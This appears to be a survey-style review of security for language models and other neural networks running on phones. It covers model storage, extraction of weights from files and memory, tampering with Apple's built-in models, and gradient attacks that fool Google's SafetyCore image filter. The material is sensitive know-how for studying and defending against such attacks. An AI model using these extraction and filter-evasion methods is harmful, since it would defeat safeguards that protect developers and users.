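# Security of language models deployed on phones: weight extraction, tampering and firmware flaws

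## How a language model is stored and run on a phone

An on-device language model is stored and run on the user's phone, laptop or tablet. The device holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and its processors do the computation. Phones have run small neural networks for years, to recognise faces or transcribe speech. Models that write text are larger and came later, but they are already common. Google (2026) reported that over 140 million devices had its Gemini Nano model. Running a model locally keeps the user's text off company servers, works without a network connection and spares the developer the server cost of each request. It also gives every device owner a copy of the model. The security of on-device models concerns what owners can do with that copy, and what other people can do if they gain some access to the device or its supply chain.

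### From prompt to output

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, divides these systems into four layers: the code that gathers input, the stored model, the software that executes it, and the hardware, which may or may not isolate the computation. Its worked examples are both image models, one that recognises traffic signs and one that classifies skin cancer. A request to a language model passes through the same layers, but running the model also creates a growing store of intermediate values.

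When someone asks a phone app to summarise a message, the app passes the text to an inference engine, the program that loads a model and runs it. Examples include Google's LiteRT, Apple's Core ML, ExecuTorch (from the PyTorch project) and the open-source llama.cpp. The engine reads a model file, which contains the weights, the computation graph (the list of operations and their order) and the tokenizer, the table used to split text into numbered pieces called tokens. The file's extension usually shows which engine it is for: .tflite for LiteRT, .mlmodel for Core ML, .pte for ExecuTorch. Standard formats make apps easier to build, but Huang and colleagues count them among the regularities that an attacker may know in advance.

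The engine turns the message into tokens, copies the weights from flash storage into working memory, and sends the operations to a processor. This can be the main processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU) or the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for running neural networks. The engine reaches the GPU or NPU through a driver, software that passes commands and memory addresses from the operating system to the chip. The choice of processor greatly affects speed. In *FlexServe*, a design for protecting language models on phones, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, on a development board. For a 128-token prompt, the computation before the first word of output took 1.94 seconds on the NPU and 30.06 seconds when the software ran in a protected area that could use only the CPU.

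The engine generates text in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it runs all the prompt's tokens through the model together. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. The engine stores these in the KV cache so it doesn't have to compute them again. In the second phase, it produces one token at a time, reading the weights again for each one and adding each token's keys and values to the cache. The tokenizer then turns the output back into text, and the app displays it.

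The KV cache can become large. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 32 layers, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a text of 32,768 tokens fills about 4.3 GB. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Talks Next-Gen Oryon CPU, Adreno GPU, and Hexagon NPU* reports that Qualcomm, the largest designer of premium Android phone chips, claims a maximum context of roughly that many tokens for its newest NPU. The cache matters for security because the engine derives every entry from the user's text, and someone who holds both the cache and the weights can work back towards what the user wrote. On a phone with no special protection, the prompt, the cache, the answer and the weights in usable form all lie in ordinary memory while the model runs.

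### Quantization and the size of the file

A model with N weights at b bits each takes N × b ÷ 8 bytes. Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits, a common precision for training, 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. Quantization shrinks the model by replacing each weight with a small whole number and storing a scale. The engine multiplies the number by the scale to approximate the original weight.

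If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, a 4-bit whole number, which has 16 possible values from −8 to 7, can cover the range with a scale of 0.1. A weight of 0.234 divided by 0.1 rounds to 2, which the engine later reads as 0.2. The error is 0.034 and can never exceed half the scale, 0.05. With 2 bits, only four values remain, so the steps must be five times as wide and the error can reach 0.25. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which increases the 1.5 GB file to about 1.7 GB.

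Rounding this coarse would degrade a model trained without it. Developers therefore often use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights reach values that still work after rounding. Apple used this method for its current generation of models but does not give the bit width in its announcement, so the Apple figures in the table below, like all the others, come from the formula alone.

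| Model | Total weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| The largest model Qualcomm claims for its phone chip | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 7.5 GB |

Quantization also limits what a thief can get, because nobody can recover the discarded digits from the file. A copied 4-bit model is therefore less precise than the developer's master copy, but it is identical to the model the phone runs and works just as well on another machine.

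Working memory is the tighter constraint. On a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB, Wu and colleagues found 8.83 GB in use right after start-up. A 3-billion-weight model at 4 bits fits easily in the remaining memory, but a 20-billion-weight model at the same precision does not. The two largest models in the table get round this limit by being sparse. Most of their weights belong to interchangeable blocks called "experts", and each computation uses only a few of them.

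Apple keeps all of AFM 3 Core Advanced in flash storage and activates between 1 and 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters (weights) at a time. Standard sparse designs require swapping experts at every token, which flash is too slow to allow. Instead, a small block that is always loaded picks a set of experts when it processes the prompt, and picks again only periodically during generation. The model runs only on Apple's most capable chips.

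Qualcomm's claim that a phone can run a 30-billion-parameter model applies to a sparse model. *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (Qualcomm, September 2026) describes a "mixture of experts", a sparse model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters to generate each token, while software moves experts from flash to memory and caches them. The post names no model or phone and gives no speed. In it, Qualcomm writes of partnering with memory and model makers to bring in such architectures. The claim is sound as a description of what the chip can hold and schedule, but it doesn't mean that a phone can run a dense model of the same size, which would have to read all 15 GB of its 4-bit weights for every token. *ИИ на 30 млрд параметров теперь помещается в смартфоне* (Antipov, 2026) identifies the chip as the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 and the first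 confirmed phone as Motorola's Signature 27, due in 2026. Antipov adds that hardware support does not guarantee the feature on every phone with the chip.

With a sparse model, an attacker who copies a phone's working memory gets only the experts loaded at that moment, and would have to collect the rest over many requests. The complete set is always in flash storage, whether encrypted or not.

### How the model reaches the phone

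A developer can put the model file in the app package, alongside the code and icons, so anyone who installs the app has the file. Developers usually ship small image and text classifiers this way, and most published measurements of model theft concern these classifiers. But a language model of a gigabyte or more makes the package unwieldy.

The operating system can supply the model instead. Apple does this with AFM 3 Core and did it with the predecessor, which also had about 3 billion parameters. Apple introduced the Foundation Models framework with that earlier generation. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models (2025)* describes how the framework lets app developers call the built-in model directly, so an app can send a prompt and receive text without including its own model file. Google's counterpart is AICore, a system service on Android 14 and later that manages Gemini Nano for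 all apps. Google describes AICore as isolated from most other software on the phone, with no internet connection of its own, so model downloads go through a separate open-source component. AICore isolates each request and stores no record of the input or output afterwards.

Gemini Nano resembles both a built-in model and a download, because AICore fetches and replaces it in the background. After an update, the phone keeps the old version alongside the new one for up to three days so that it can revert without downloading gigabytes again, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. During that time, an owner who can read the system's storage has two complete versions to compare. Google's Chrome also offers Gemini Nano on desktop computers, where the browser downloads the model and web pages call it through the browser's interfaces.

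The remaining route is for the app to download the model after installation. This suits developers who want to use their own model, or a modified one, rather than the shared one. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, Muntenescu presented this as a choice between two Android tools: ML Kit, which gives apps access to Gemini Nano through a managed interface, and LiteRT-LM, which runs whatever model the developer supplies. A search of the app's package won't find a downloaded model, though the file ends up on the same storage.

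Gemma 4, Google's family of models with openly downloadable weights, reaches phones by two of these routes. Developers can ship its small variants, E2B and E4B, in their own apps. Google has also made Gemma 4 the base of the next Gemini Nano. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) lists a "Fast" version built on E2B and a "Full" version built on E4B, both in preview in April 2026. Anyone can obtain the Gemma weights legitimately, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting them from an app. In Gemini Nano 4, only whatever changes Google made to the public base can be secret.

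### The layers of control

What a person can read or alter on a phone depends on their level of access. The app sandbox is the outermost barrier. The operating system gives each app its own identity, storage and memory, and blocks apps from reading each other's data. A malicious app that stays within its sandbox can call a shared model like any other app, but it cannot open another app's model file.

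The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the sandbox. It controls which memory each program may use, and whoever controls the kernel can read the files and memory of every app. Full control of the operating system is called root access. Owners can obtain it deliberately ("rooting" on Android, "jailbreaking" on iPhones), and intruders can obtain it by exploiting a flaw. A defence that relies on the kernel depends on a very large program. The Linux kernel, which Android uses, has about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, according to Wu and colleagues. Any one phone is less exposed than that count suggests, because it runs only part of the code and has fixes for many of the flaws.

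A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates even from the kernel. On most phones it is ARM's TrustZone, which splits the processor into a "secure world" and a "normal world". Software in the normal world, including the operating system and apps, cannot access memory assigned to the secure world, but software in the secure world can read all memory. Phone makers set aside a small, fixed amount of secure memory for tasks such as protecting encryption keys. They leave the NPU in the normal world, so a language model ordinarily runs there too. Later sections describe designs that move the model into the secure world.

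Firmware, the low-level software that starts the device or runs inside its chips, sits beneath all of these layers. Boot firmware runs before the operating system and sets up the division between the two worlds. Under verified boot, each stage of the start-up checks the digital signature of the next before running it, so an altered kernel will not start. These checks cover only what the phone loads at start-up, so an attacker can still exploit a flaw in a genuine kernel later. Wu and colleagues assume a kernel that is sound at start-up and compromised afterwards. If the boot firmware itself is malicious, none of the layers above it can be relied on.

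### What is at stake, and against whom

With a cloud model, the provider controls all of these layers. The phone sends a prompt and shows the answer, while the weights, the KV cache and the engine stay on the provider's servers. A determined user can train an imitation on the model's outputs but cannot copy or change the weights. The provider receives the user's text and can watch for abuse, withdraw an account and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. With an on-device model, the provider loses these controls and the user can get at the weights, though the user's text can stay private from the provider. An update cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

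Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they target the input, the stored model or the running computation. Sorting them by position is also useful, because an attacker's position determines which losses are possible.

The owner of the phone has unlimited time, can obtain root access on many devices, and can open the case. The developer's main loss is secrecy, since a competitor or researcher can buy one phone and extract the weights that the developer paid to train. Tampering matters less, because an owner who alters the copy on their own phone affects mainly themselves, unless the alteration removes safety limits or a payment check and the owner passes the result on. Privacy is not at risk, since the text belongs to the owner. The owner is the hardest adversary to defend against, and many defences do not cover this case. Wu and colleagues, for instance, protect the weights from a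 hostile kernel but exclude physical attacks from their scope. Qualcomm advertises encryption of models on its chips as a help against "jailbreaks", which makes it a defence against alteration as much as theft.

An intruder who gets into someone else's phone through a malicious app or a system flaw mainly wants the user's text: the messages, screen contents and documents that pass through the prompt and the KV cache. The intruder's second interest is tampering, because replacing or editing the model can influence every summary and suggested reply the victim later reads. The weights of a mass-market model are worth little to the intruder, who could buy the same phone and study it instead. They become sensitive in this case only if someone has tuned them on the user's personal data.

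The third adversary acts before the phone or app reaches the user. This may be someone who alters the model inside a popular app and redistributes the app, someone who uploads a doctored model file for developers to download, or someone at a factory or chip supplier with access to firmware. The attack compromises integrity first, and a single alteration can reach every device that receives the altered app, model or firmware. Altered firmware or app code can also collect the text of all those users. This attacker has little need to defeat the phone's protections one by one, because an altered app arrives with a valid signature, although not the original developer's, and the sandbox and kernel run it like any other app.

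## Extracting the weights from files and memory

A phone's owner can reach the weights of an on-device model in the files in storage and, while the model runs, in working memory. Static extraction recovers the model from the files without running the app, and a script can repeat it across thousands of apps. Memory extraction copies the model after the engine has loaded it, which takes work on each app but gets past encryption. Most published success rates are for small classifiers and don't transfer directly to language models, though much of the reasoning does.

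### From a package to a working model

An Android app comes as a compressed archive that free tools can unpack on any computer. Developers tend to store the model with the app's bundled resources, under a filename with a standard extension. Huang and colleagues describe an early tool that mainly scanned the unpacked folder for extensions such as .tflite. Renaming the file defeats that search, so a later tool, ModelXRay, also searches for words associated with neural networks, such as the names of layer types. A LiteRT model can also be identified by the version marker it contains, such as "TFL3", whatever its filename.

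The same approach works on an operating system. Apple distributes its system software as firmware images that anyone can download. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) mounted several of these images on a computer and copied out the models without needing an iPhone or a jailbreak.

The next step is to recover the graph and the weights. This is trivial if the format is documented, because ordinary developer tools can open the file. Apple's compiled Core ML bundles are harder because Apple doesn't publish their layout, and its desktop tools can't load them without a manifest, an index file that the bundles lack because the phone doesn't need it. Agyemang and colleagues wrote software that extracts the network's description and weights from a bundle, rewrites the description in the form the desktop tools expect, then loads the result and runs a prediction to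 check it. This worked for 155 of the 855 compiled bundles they tried. Most of the others, 566, lacked the kind of description the software converts but still ran in Apple's own engine.

An attacker who gets a stolen model to load may still be unable to use it. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker also has to know what the inputs and outputs mean. An image classifier may return a thousand scores, and the code that matches one of them to the word "bird" may be elsewhere in the app. This is mostly not an obstacle with language models, because they take in and produce text, and the tokenizer that converts text to and from tokens usually comes with the weights.

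### How often developers leave the model readable

In 2019 Xu and colleagues searched 16,500 apps from Google Play and found 211 neural networks. According to Nayan and colleagues, developers had encrypted only 19.2% of these networks and obfuscated 39.2%, altering the files to make them hard to interpret. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun, Lu and Mislove, 2021) covered three app stores. Its main result, as cited in *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), was that 41% of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all. The share of unprotected models ranged from 34% to 76% depending on the store.

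Those figures are old, but a much larger search found little improvement. Nayan and colleagues ran ModelXRay over about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and found about 16,500 models. They could read 48.81% of these, or about 8,000, in plaintext. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes this study as having "successfully extracted 16,500 ML models", but that figure is the number of models found, including protected ones.

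Even 8,000 overstates the loss, because many apps contain the same model. After removing duplicates, Nayan and colleagues had about 3,000 unique models, of which about 1,000 (33.83%) were in plaintext. The share is lower among unique models because the unprotected ones recur in more apps. Sun and colleagues had already found one model in more than 80 apps. A model used that widely is probably a free, off-the-shelf one that nobody needs to steal, so the lower percentage better measures what developers could lose.

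The share of models stored in plaintext rose between 2020 and 2023, even as more defences became available. Nayan and colleagues suspect that the available tools don't fit what developers use. Most protections are tied to one vendor's products, and those from research mostly target TensorFlow, the format of only about 7% of the models they collected. They did not count language models delivered outside the app package.

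### Why encryption doesn't stop the owner

Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML both let developers ship a model encrypted with AES, the standard cipher, and the app decrypts the model when it needs it. The delay is negligible for a small model. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB file on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds. They consider even conventional encryption highly effective against large-scale extraction, because a script that scans packages finds only unreadable data.

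The owner of the phone can get around encryption of the model file. To produce output, the inference engine multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the input, which gives a meaningless result if the weights are encrypted. The app must therefore decrypt the model into memory before the engine can use it. The app also needs the key, which some developers have shipped inside the same package. Fetching the key from a server protects the stored file, but the owner can still copy the decrypted model from memory after the app has used the key. Homomorphic encryption, which permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would avoid the plaintext copy, but Nayan and colleagues judge its overhead far too large for practical use.

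To extract a model from memory, the owner runs the app on a phone they fully control and attaches an instrumentation tool, which inserts monitoring code into a running program. They use the app until it calls the model. The monitoring code then either intercepts the function that passes the model to the engine or searches memory for a format marker, and the owner copies that region of memory. Sun and colleagues built a tool that works this way, ModelXtractor, and recovered models protected by three layers of encryption. Li and colleagues report that Sun's team extracted models from 66% of the apps that protected them. If that rate held for every protected app, an owner could extract models from about 80% of the machine-learning apps in the 2021 study, including those that left their models unprotected.

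Nayan and colleagues did much worse with the same tool. They had only 27 unique encrypted models in the formats it supports, tried 10 chosen at random, and recovered no complete, useful model. The obstacles they report were practical rather than cryptographic. Some apps could not run with the instrumentation attached, some never called the model, and others required a phone number from a particular country or an account at a local bank to start the feature. It was also hard to tell where in memory a model began and ended. Ten models is a small sample, and the result mainly reflects how badly the method scales. A competitor who wants one particular model can get past some of these obstacles, for example by opening the required bank account.

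Newer tools automate more of the work. DeMistify identifies the smallest part of an app's code needed to run the model, then generates scripts that make the app run that code for the attacker. The app decrypts the model itself, and the scripts can bypass licence checks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that DeMistify could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). That figure measures reuse, so it doesn't show how many decrypted weight files an attacker could save and redistribute. Huang and colleagues still regard extraction as far from trivial, because custom encryption or a custom engine makes the model harder to identify and recover.

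Language models' weights also have to be in memory as plaintext while the model runs, since the engine reads them again for every token. Starting a language model is also easier, because it takes only a prompt, while a bank's card reader requires an account. But these tools were built for older formats, and ModelXtractor supports only TensorFlow and LiteRT files, so an attacker would have to adapt them to an engine such as llama.cpp. A trusted execution environment would prevent the operating system from reading the plaintext weights.

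### Models compiled into native code

Some developers use a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or GLOW to turn the network into native code instead of shipping a model file. Each operation becomes a machine-code function, and the weights become data inside the program. A search for model files therefore finds nothing, and someone who opens the program sees only processor instructions.

Li and colleagues built NeuroDeX to reverse this. It first runs the program through Ghidra, a public decompiler that turns machine code back into roughly readable source code. It then identifies the operation each function performs. In TVM programs, it uses the sizes of a function's inputs and outputs to narrow the possibilities, and a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) chooses among the rest by reading the decompiled code.

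Each operation also has settings, which NeuroDeX often recovers by arithmetic. A convolution slides a small filter over an image. Its output height O depends on the input height I, the filter size K, the padding P added at each edge and the stride S, the number of pixels the filter moves at a time:

O = ⌊(I + 2P − K) ÷ S⌋ + 1

The output size O, input size I and filter size K are known, so NeuroDeX tries small whole numbers for the stride S and padding P until the equation holds. Suppose the input is 224 pixels high, the filter 7 and the output 112. A stride of 1 would give an output of at least 218, which is too large. A stride of 2 with a padding of 3 gives 112. Other settings appear in the code as constants. For example, repeated multiplication by 0.020408, which is 1/49, means that the function averages over a 7 × 7 window. The language model sometimes misinterprets these constants. In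 one case it inferred a window size of 17 from 1/169, when the correct size was 13.

To connect the operations, NeuroDeX runs the program on any valid input and records the memory addresses that each function uses. If one function writes its output to the address where another reads its input, the two are neighbours in the graph. It also reads the weights from memory this way. This last stage is a form of memory extraction, and the attacker must be able to run the program and watch its memory.

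Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 vision networks, some of them for ARM processors, the type used in phones. In the 88 programs that were not quantized, it identified the operations with 99.22% accuracy for those compiled with TVM and 97.62% for those compiled with GLOW. After corrections, the recovered models were nearly identical to the originals, but half of the identification errors were of a kind that someone had to trace by manually checking the decompiled code. For the four networks they timed, identifying the operations and settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes per program.

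NeuroDeX recovered quantized programs less accurately, because their code contains whole numbers and the decompiler must also find the scales that turn them back into weights. Across eight such programs, the recovered model's top prediction matched the original's on an average of 72% of test images. The worst result was 26.4%, for a program that used one scale throughout. Where the scales differed between layers, NeuroDeX kept the recovered numbers fixed and trained only the missing scales on the original model's outputs for 5,000 images, which gave at least 73.0% agreement. A network of the same structure trained from scratch on those images reached at most 0.6%, so nearly all of the success came from the extracted weights. An earlier tool, REDLC, used trained neural networks to identify the operations, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues report 99% accuracy in recovering 18 models compiled with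 TVM.

The largest network in the NeuroDeX tests had 138 million weights, while a small phone language model has 3 billion. Li and colleagues say that NeuroDeX's main components would still work on language models but would need considerable adaptation, because the compiler breaks attention, a core step in language models, into many low-level operations. They also knew of no mature way to compile a language model into a standalone program for a phone. The engines that run language models on phones usually load the weights from a separate file, so a thief can get them without decompiling anything.

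### Apple's built-in models

Agyemang and colleagues searched the firmware images for the Core ML models inside Apple's operating systems. They also collected models from an iPhone X and from a virtual iPhone running a jailbroken iOS 26.1. In total they found 1,137 "artifacts" (model files, compiled bundles and loose weight files), including many duplicates across Apple's platforms. The virtual iPhone alone held 320 model files for jobs such as speech output, search ranking, battery management and filtering text messages. The models are small and specialised, and all the weight files together take up about 0.8 GB, roughly the size of a single 3-billion-weight language model at 2 bits per weight.

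In 368 of the artifacts, the learned parameters were in plaintext. Part of this count comes from a loose test. Agyemang and colleagues took a sample of up to 64 KiB from each weight file, read the bytes as 32-bit numbers and checked that the values were plausible. The 281 files that passed total 369.61 MiB. But a sample in which every value is the same, such as a run of zeros, also passes, and 43 of the files passed on such samples alone. Without them, the total is 238 files and 177.14 MiB, less than half the original size.

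Some of the other 769 artifacts may be unencrypted. Many contain quantized weights, which a test for 32-bit numbers can miss, and Agyemang and colleagues found no encryption in any of the four ways that Apple stores weights. They therefore call 368 a lower bound, although the 43 weak samples could make that count too high.

Agyemang and colleagues also altered two models on the virtual iPhone. The first, whose weight file is 208 bytes long, chooses between grouping a user's interactions and showing the most recent. Overwriting four weights, 16 bytes in all, changed its answer from grouping to most recent on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. The second predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, and reversing the signs in 64 bytes of its weights changed every answer. The researchers loaded both models themselves and did not observe an Apple system service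 acting on the altered output. The 16 bytes are also a thirteenth of the first model's weight file. The same fraction of a 3-billion-weight language model would be about 230 million weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about how small an edit could change one.

None of the inspected code checked a weight file when the system loaded it. These models are protected by the seal on the system volume, which the phone verifies as a whole at start-up and then treats as read-only. On the jailbroken device, one operation made the volume writable until the next restart, which restored the original answers. An intruder with root access on an otherwise unmodified phone could read every model but not change the sealed ones. A lasting change would require control of the start-up chain. If the system had checked each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, when loading the model,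 it would have caught all of these edits.

Agyemang and colleagues filed three reports with Apple. One described a crash when an app loads Apple's hand-gesture model, and the other two described internal build identifiers and a storage path that Apple had left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but replied that it "does not cross a security boundary", and declined all three reports. The researchers agree with that judgement. They did not report the tampering result because it requires root access, so Apple's reply doesn't cover it.

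### Auditing what a system model does

Someone with the access to copy a model can also test it. Apple's text-message filter sorts messages into categories such as promotional and transactional, and users have no practical way to check how accurate it is. With the files on their own machines, Agyemang and colleagues wrote ten phishing messages and ran them through three families of the filter. Each family labelled eight or nine of the ten as transactional, the category for messages like delivery notices and bank alerts. The researchers tested only the model's labels, not where the messages would land in the inbox.

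Quality also varied by region. On a set of 20 ordinary messages, the Indian English filter was right every time, while one Brazilian Portuguese filter was right 55% of the time and labelled only 10% of promotional messages correctly. The two filters have nearly identical descriptions, and the only difference Agyemang and colleagues found was in the component that turns text into numbers. Each message counts for five percentage points on such a small test, but a gap of nine messages is hard to attribute to chance.

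The US English filter was harder to audit. Agyemang and colleagues had its weights but not the component that prepares the text, so they built a substitute. The filter's results with this substitute may not match those on a real phone. Someone auditing a language model without its original tokenizer would have a similar problem.

Spammers can use the same files to test tricks against the filter on their own computers, without sending any messages. For example, inserting invisible characters between the letters of a message changed the Indian English filter's answer for 13 of the 20 messages. Keeping the weights secret would make this testing harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding the weakness and reporting it.

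### Gemini Nano and Apple's language model

None of these studies measured the extraction of Gemini Nano or of Apple's language model, so their percentages give no extraction rate for either.

The way companies deliver these models determines where an attacker would look. On Android, an owner needs root access to read Gemini Nano's files. Chrome's copy on a desktop computer is easier to reach because the machine's owner usually has administrator rights already. Agyemang and colleagues describe a delivery route in which the phone downloads some of Apple's models separately and stores them outside the sealed volume. An intruder with root access could replace one of these files without breaking the seal, though Apple could still check a signature when loading it. If the file were encrypted, an owner with root access could still try to extract the weights from memory, as long as the engine runs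 in the normal world.

Auditors need the weights less here than for the message filter, because developers can already prompt both built-in models and study the answers. Extracting the weights would also let auditors inspect them directly, compare versions, and keep testing a model after the company has replaced it.

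## What access to the weights makes possible

An attacker who extracts a model gains white-box access, meaning they know its weights and structure. They can then calculate which change to an input will mislead the model instead of finding one by trial and error. They can also retrain the copy, run it without the filters that surround it on the phone, or put it in a competing product. Huang and colleagues found in their survey that research on phone models had concentrated on vision and left the security of language processing largely unexplored.

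### How gradients guide an attack

A gradient is a list of numbers showing how strongly an output responds to a small change in each of the quantities it depends on. During training, a developer computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the error.

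Take a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, weights of 2 and −1, and no bias (a constant added to the score):

score = 2x₁ − x₂

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.6, 0.3) scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so it belongs to class A. The gradient is (2, −1), so the attacker can reduce the score by lowering the first input and raising the second. Moving each by 0.4 gives (0.2, 0.7), which scores 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and changes the answer to class B.

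Someone without the weights doesn't know whether to raise or lower each input. There are four ways to shift both inputs by 0.4, and the other three give scores of 0.5, 1.3 and 2.1, all still in class A. Trying four combinations is easy, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far too many to try every combination.

The number of inputs also explains why the change can be invisible. In the example, the score moved by 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2, which is the step size multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes. Every additional input adds to that sum, so an attacker can change the score of a large image a lot while barely changing any one pixel. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out. If all 150,528 weights were about the same size, random changes would typically move the score about 388 times less (the square root of 150,528) than changes that follow the gradient.

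The gradient of a real network is accurate only close to the current input, because the network is not a single weighted sum. Attackers therefore take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and keep the total change below a chosen limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

### From look-alike models to the app's own gradients

Phone formats such as LiteRT's (formerly TensorFlow Lite, or TFLite) are built for running models, not training them, and don't provide gradients. Early attackers got around this by finding a similar model that provided them. Many app developers start from a public image network, keep most of its layers, and train the last few on their own pictures. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) used these public networks to attack 10 Android apps and succeeded with all of them.

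Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, refined the approach. They compared each app's model with public ones, layer by layer, using the formula

similarity = (L − D) ÷ L

where L is the total number of layers in the two models and D is the number of layers to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. They treated a result of 80% or more as a match. Comparing the weights then showed which layers the app's developer had left unchanged. In one example, retraining only the end of a 156-layer network left 154 layers, or 98.72%, identical to the public original.

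After identifying the parent model, Huang and Chen trained a stand-in model to separate the class they wanted to attack from everything else. They used the stand-in's gradients to alter images, then tested those images on the app's real model. The attack worked on 38 of 53 apps (71.7%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs. All 53 used a retrained public model, so the result doesn't cover models that developers trained from scratch.

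Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, removed the need for a stand-in model. They extracted 244 TFLite models from a collection of 173,905 Google Play apps and tried to convert them to PyTorch, which can compute gradients. Existing converters worked on only 16 because the phone versions contained quantized weights and specialised operations that PyTorch could not handle.

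Their tool, REOM, restores approximate full-precision weights and replaces many phone-specific operations with combinations of basic ones. For a custom operation, it looks for a standard operation with a similar name and checks that the outputs nearly match. REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%), and all 18 failures involved custom or obsolete operations. On nine image classifiers with public test data, the converted models' accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of that of the original models.

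Zhou and colleagues then compared attacks using the converted models with attacks using stand-ins. The table gives the percentage of images that PGD caused the app's model to misclassify, counting only images it had classified correctly before the attack. The size of the change is measured as a distance between the original and altered images.

| Classifier | Converted model, change of 0.01 | Converted model, change of 0.1 | Converted model, change of 1.0 | Stand-in, change of 1.0 |
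|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (ImageNet) | 89.03% | 96.14% | 99.65% | 10.23% |
| Birds | 56.00% | 67.99% | 99.49% | 27.72% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 20.58% | 100% | 3.02% |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 31.05% | 100% | 12.42% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller, comes from the ImageNet classifier and is the most favourable of the nine. With the smallest change, the attack fooled fewer than 3% of images on four classifiers. With the largest, it fooled at least 96% on every classifier, while attacks using the stand-ins fooled between 2% and 41%. These percentages count images, so they can't be compared directly with the 71.7% of apps in *Smart App Attack*. Still, using the model's own gradients clearly makes the attack much stronger.

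An attacker can still target an app without access to its weights. Huang and colleagues describe one method that records an app's answers to many inputs and trains an imitation model on them, and another that attacks iPhone apps by studying their Android counterparts. Keeping a model file secret on one platform therefore achieves little if the developer ships a similar model unprotected on the other.

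Many apps are also in less danger than high success rates suggest, because the attacker has to control what the model sees. The user of a skin-cancer app normally photographs their own skin, so an attacker would have to alter the picture before it reached the model. Huang and colleagues consider this a strong and often impractical assumption. The assumption is much easier to meet when the app checks material that other people send.

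### SafetyCore

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 as an Android system service that detects sensitive content, such as nudity, without sending the user's images to a server. Google Messages uses it to blur such images and warn the recipient. The sender chooses the image, so an attacker can control the input, which is not possible in most app attacks.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) studied the SafetyCore service on a Pixel 6 running Android 15. They searched its downloaded files for the TFLite format marker and found an unencrypted model, so they didn't need to extract it from memory. They used REOM to convert the model to PyTorch and approximate its original weights from the quantized ones, using scales stored in the file. They saw no significant difference between the converted model's behaviour and the original's, so quantization had not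 protected the detector.

Guyomard and colleagues still had to work out what the model's outputs meant. It took a 224 × 224 colour image and returned four numbers, some of which rose above 0.5 for explicit test images but not for harmless ones. The last operation in the network was a sigmoid, which turns each score into a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. From this, they inferred that the model checked for several kinds of content at once, and they chose a matching measure of error for PGD to increase.

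The researchers altered three harmless images so that the extracted model classified them as explicit. When they sent the images to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three and displayed its warning. An attack prepared on the converted copy therefore also works on the real service. The same procedure in reverse should make the detector miss an explicit image. The researchers describe this bypass but, for ethical reasons, do not illustrate it.

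Guyomard and colleagues conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, for any image, because all Android devices share the same model. But their published evidence consists of three altered images that triggered false warnings, and they give no success rate for causing false warnings or for evading the filter. The test conditions also favoured the attack, because the images were already the model's input size and in a lossless format. The researchers note that JPEG compression would remove part of the alteration, so an attacker sending ordinary photographs would need changes that survive compression and resizing.

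Google could replace the model, and images made for the old version might stop working, but an attacker could extract the new version and start again. Training the detector on altered images would make it harder to fool but tends to reduce its performance. Blocking individual images would not help because the attacker can keep generating new variants.

The researchers also used the weights to attempt model inversion, which searches for inputs that reveal what the training data looked like, but the search quickly collapsed. They attribute the failure to the variety of images within each category and the overlap between categories. An attacker with a copied classifier can therefore find it easy to fool without being able to recover its training images.

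### Attacks on language models

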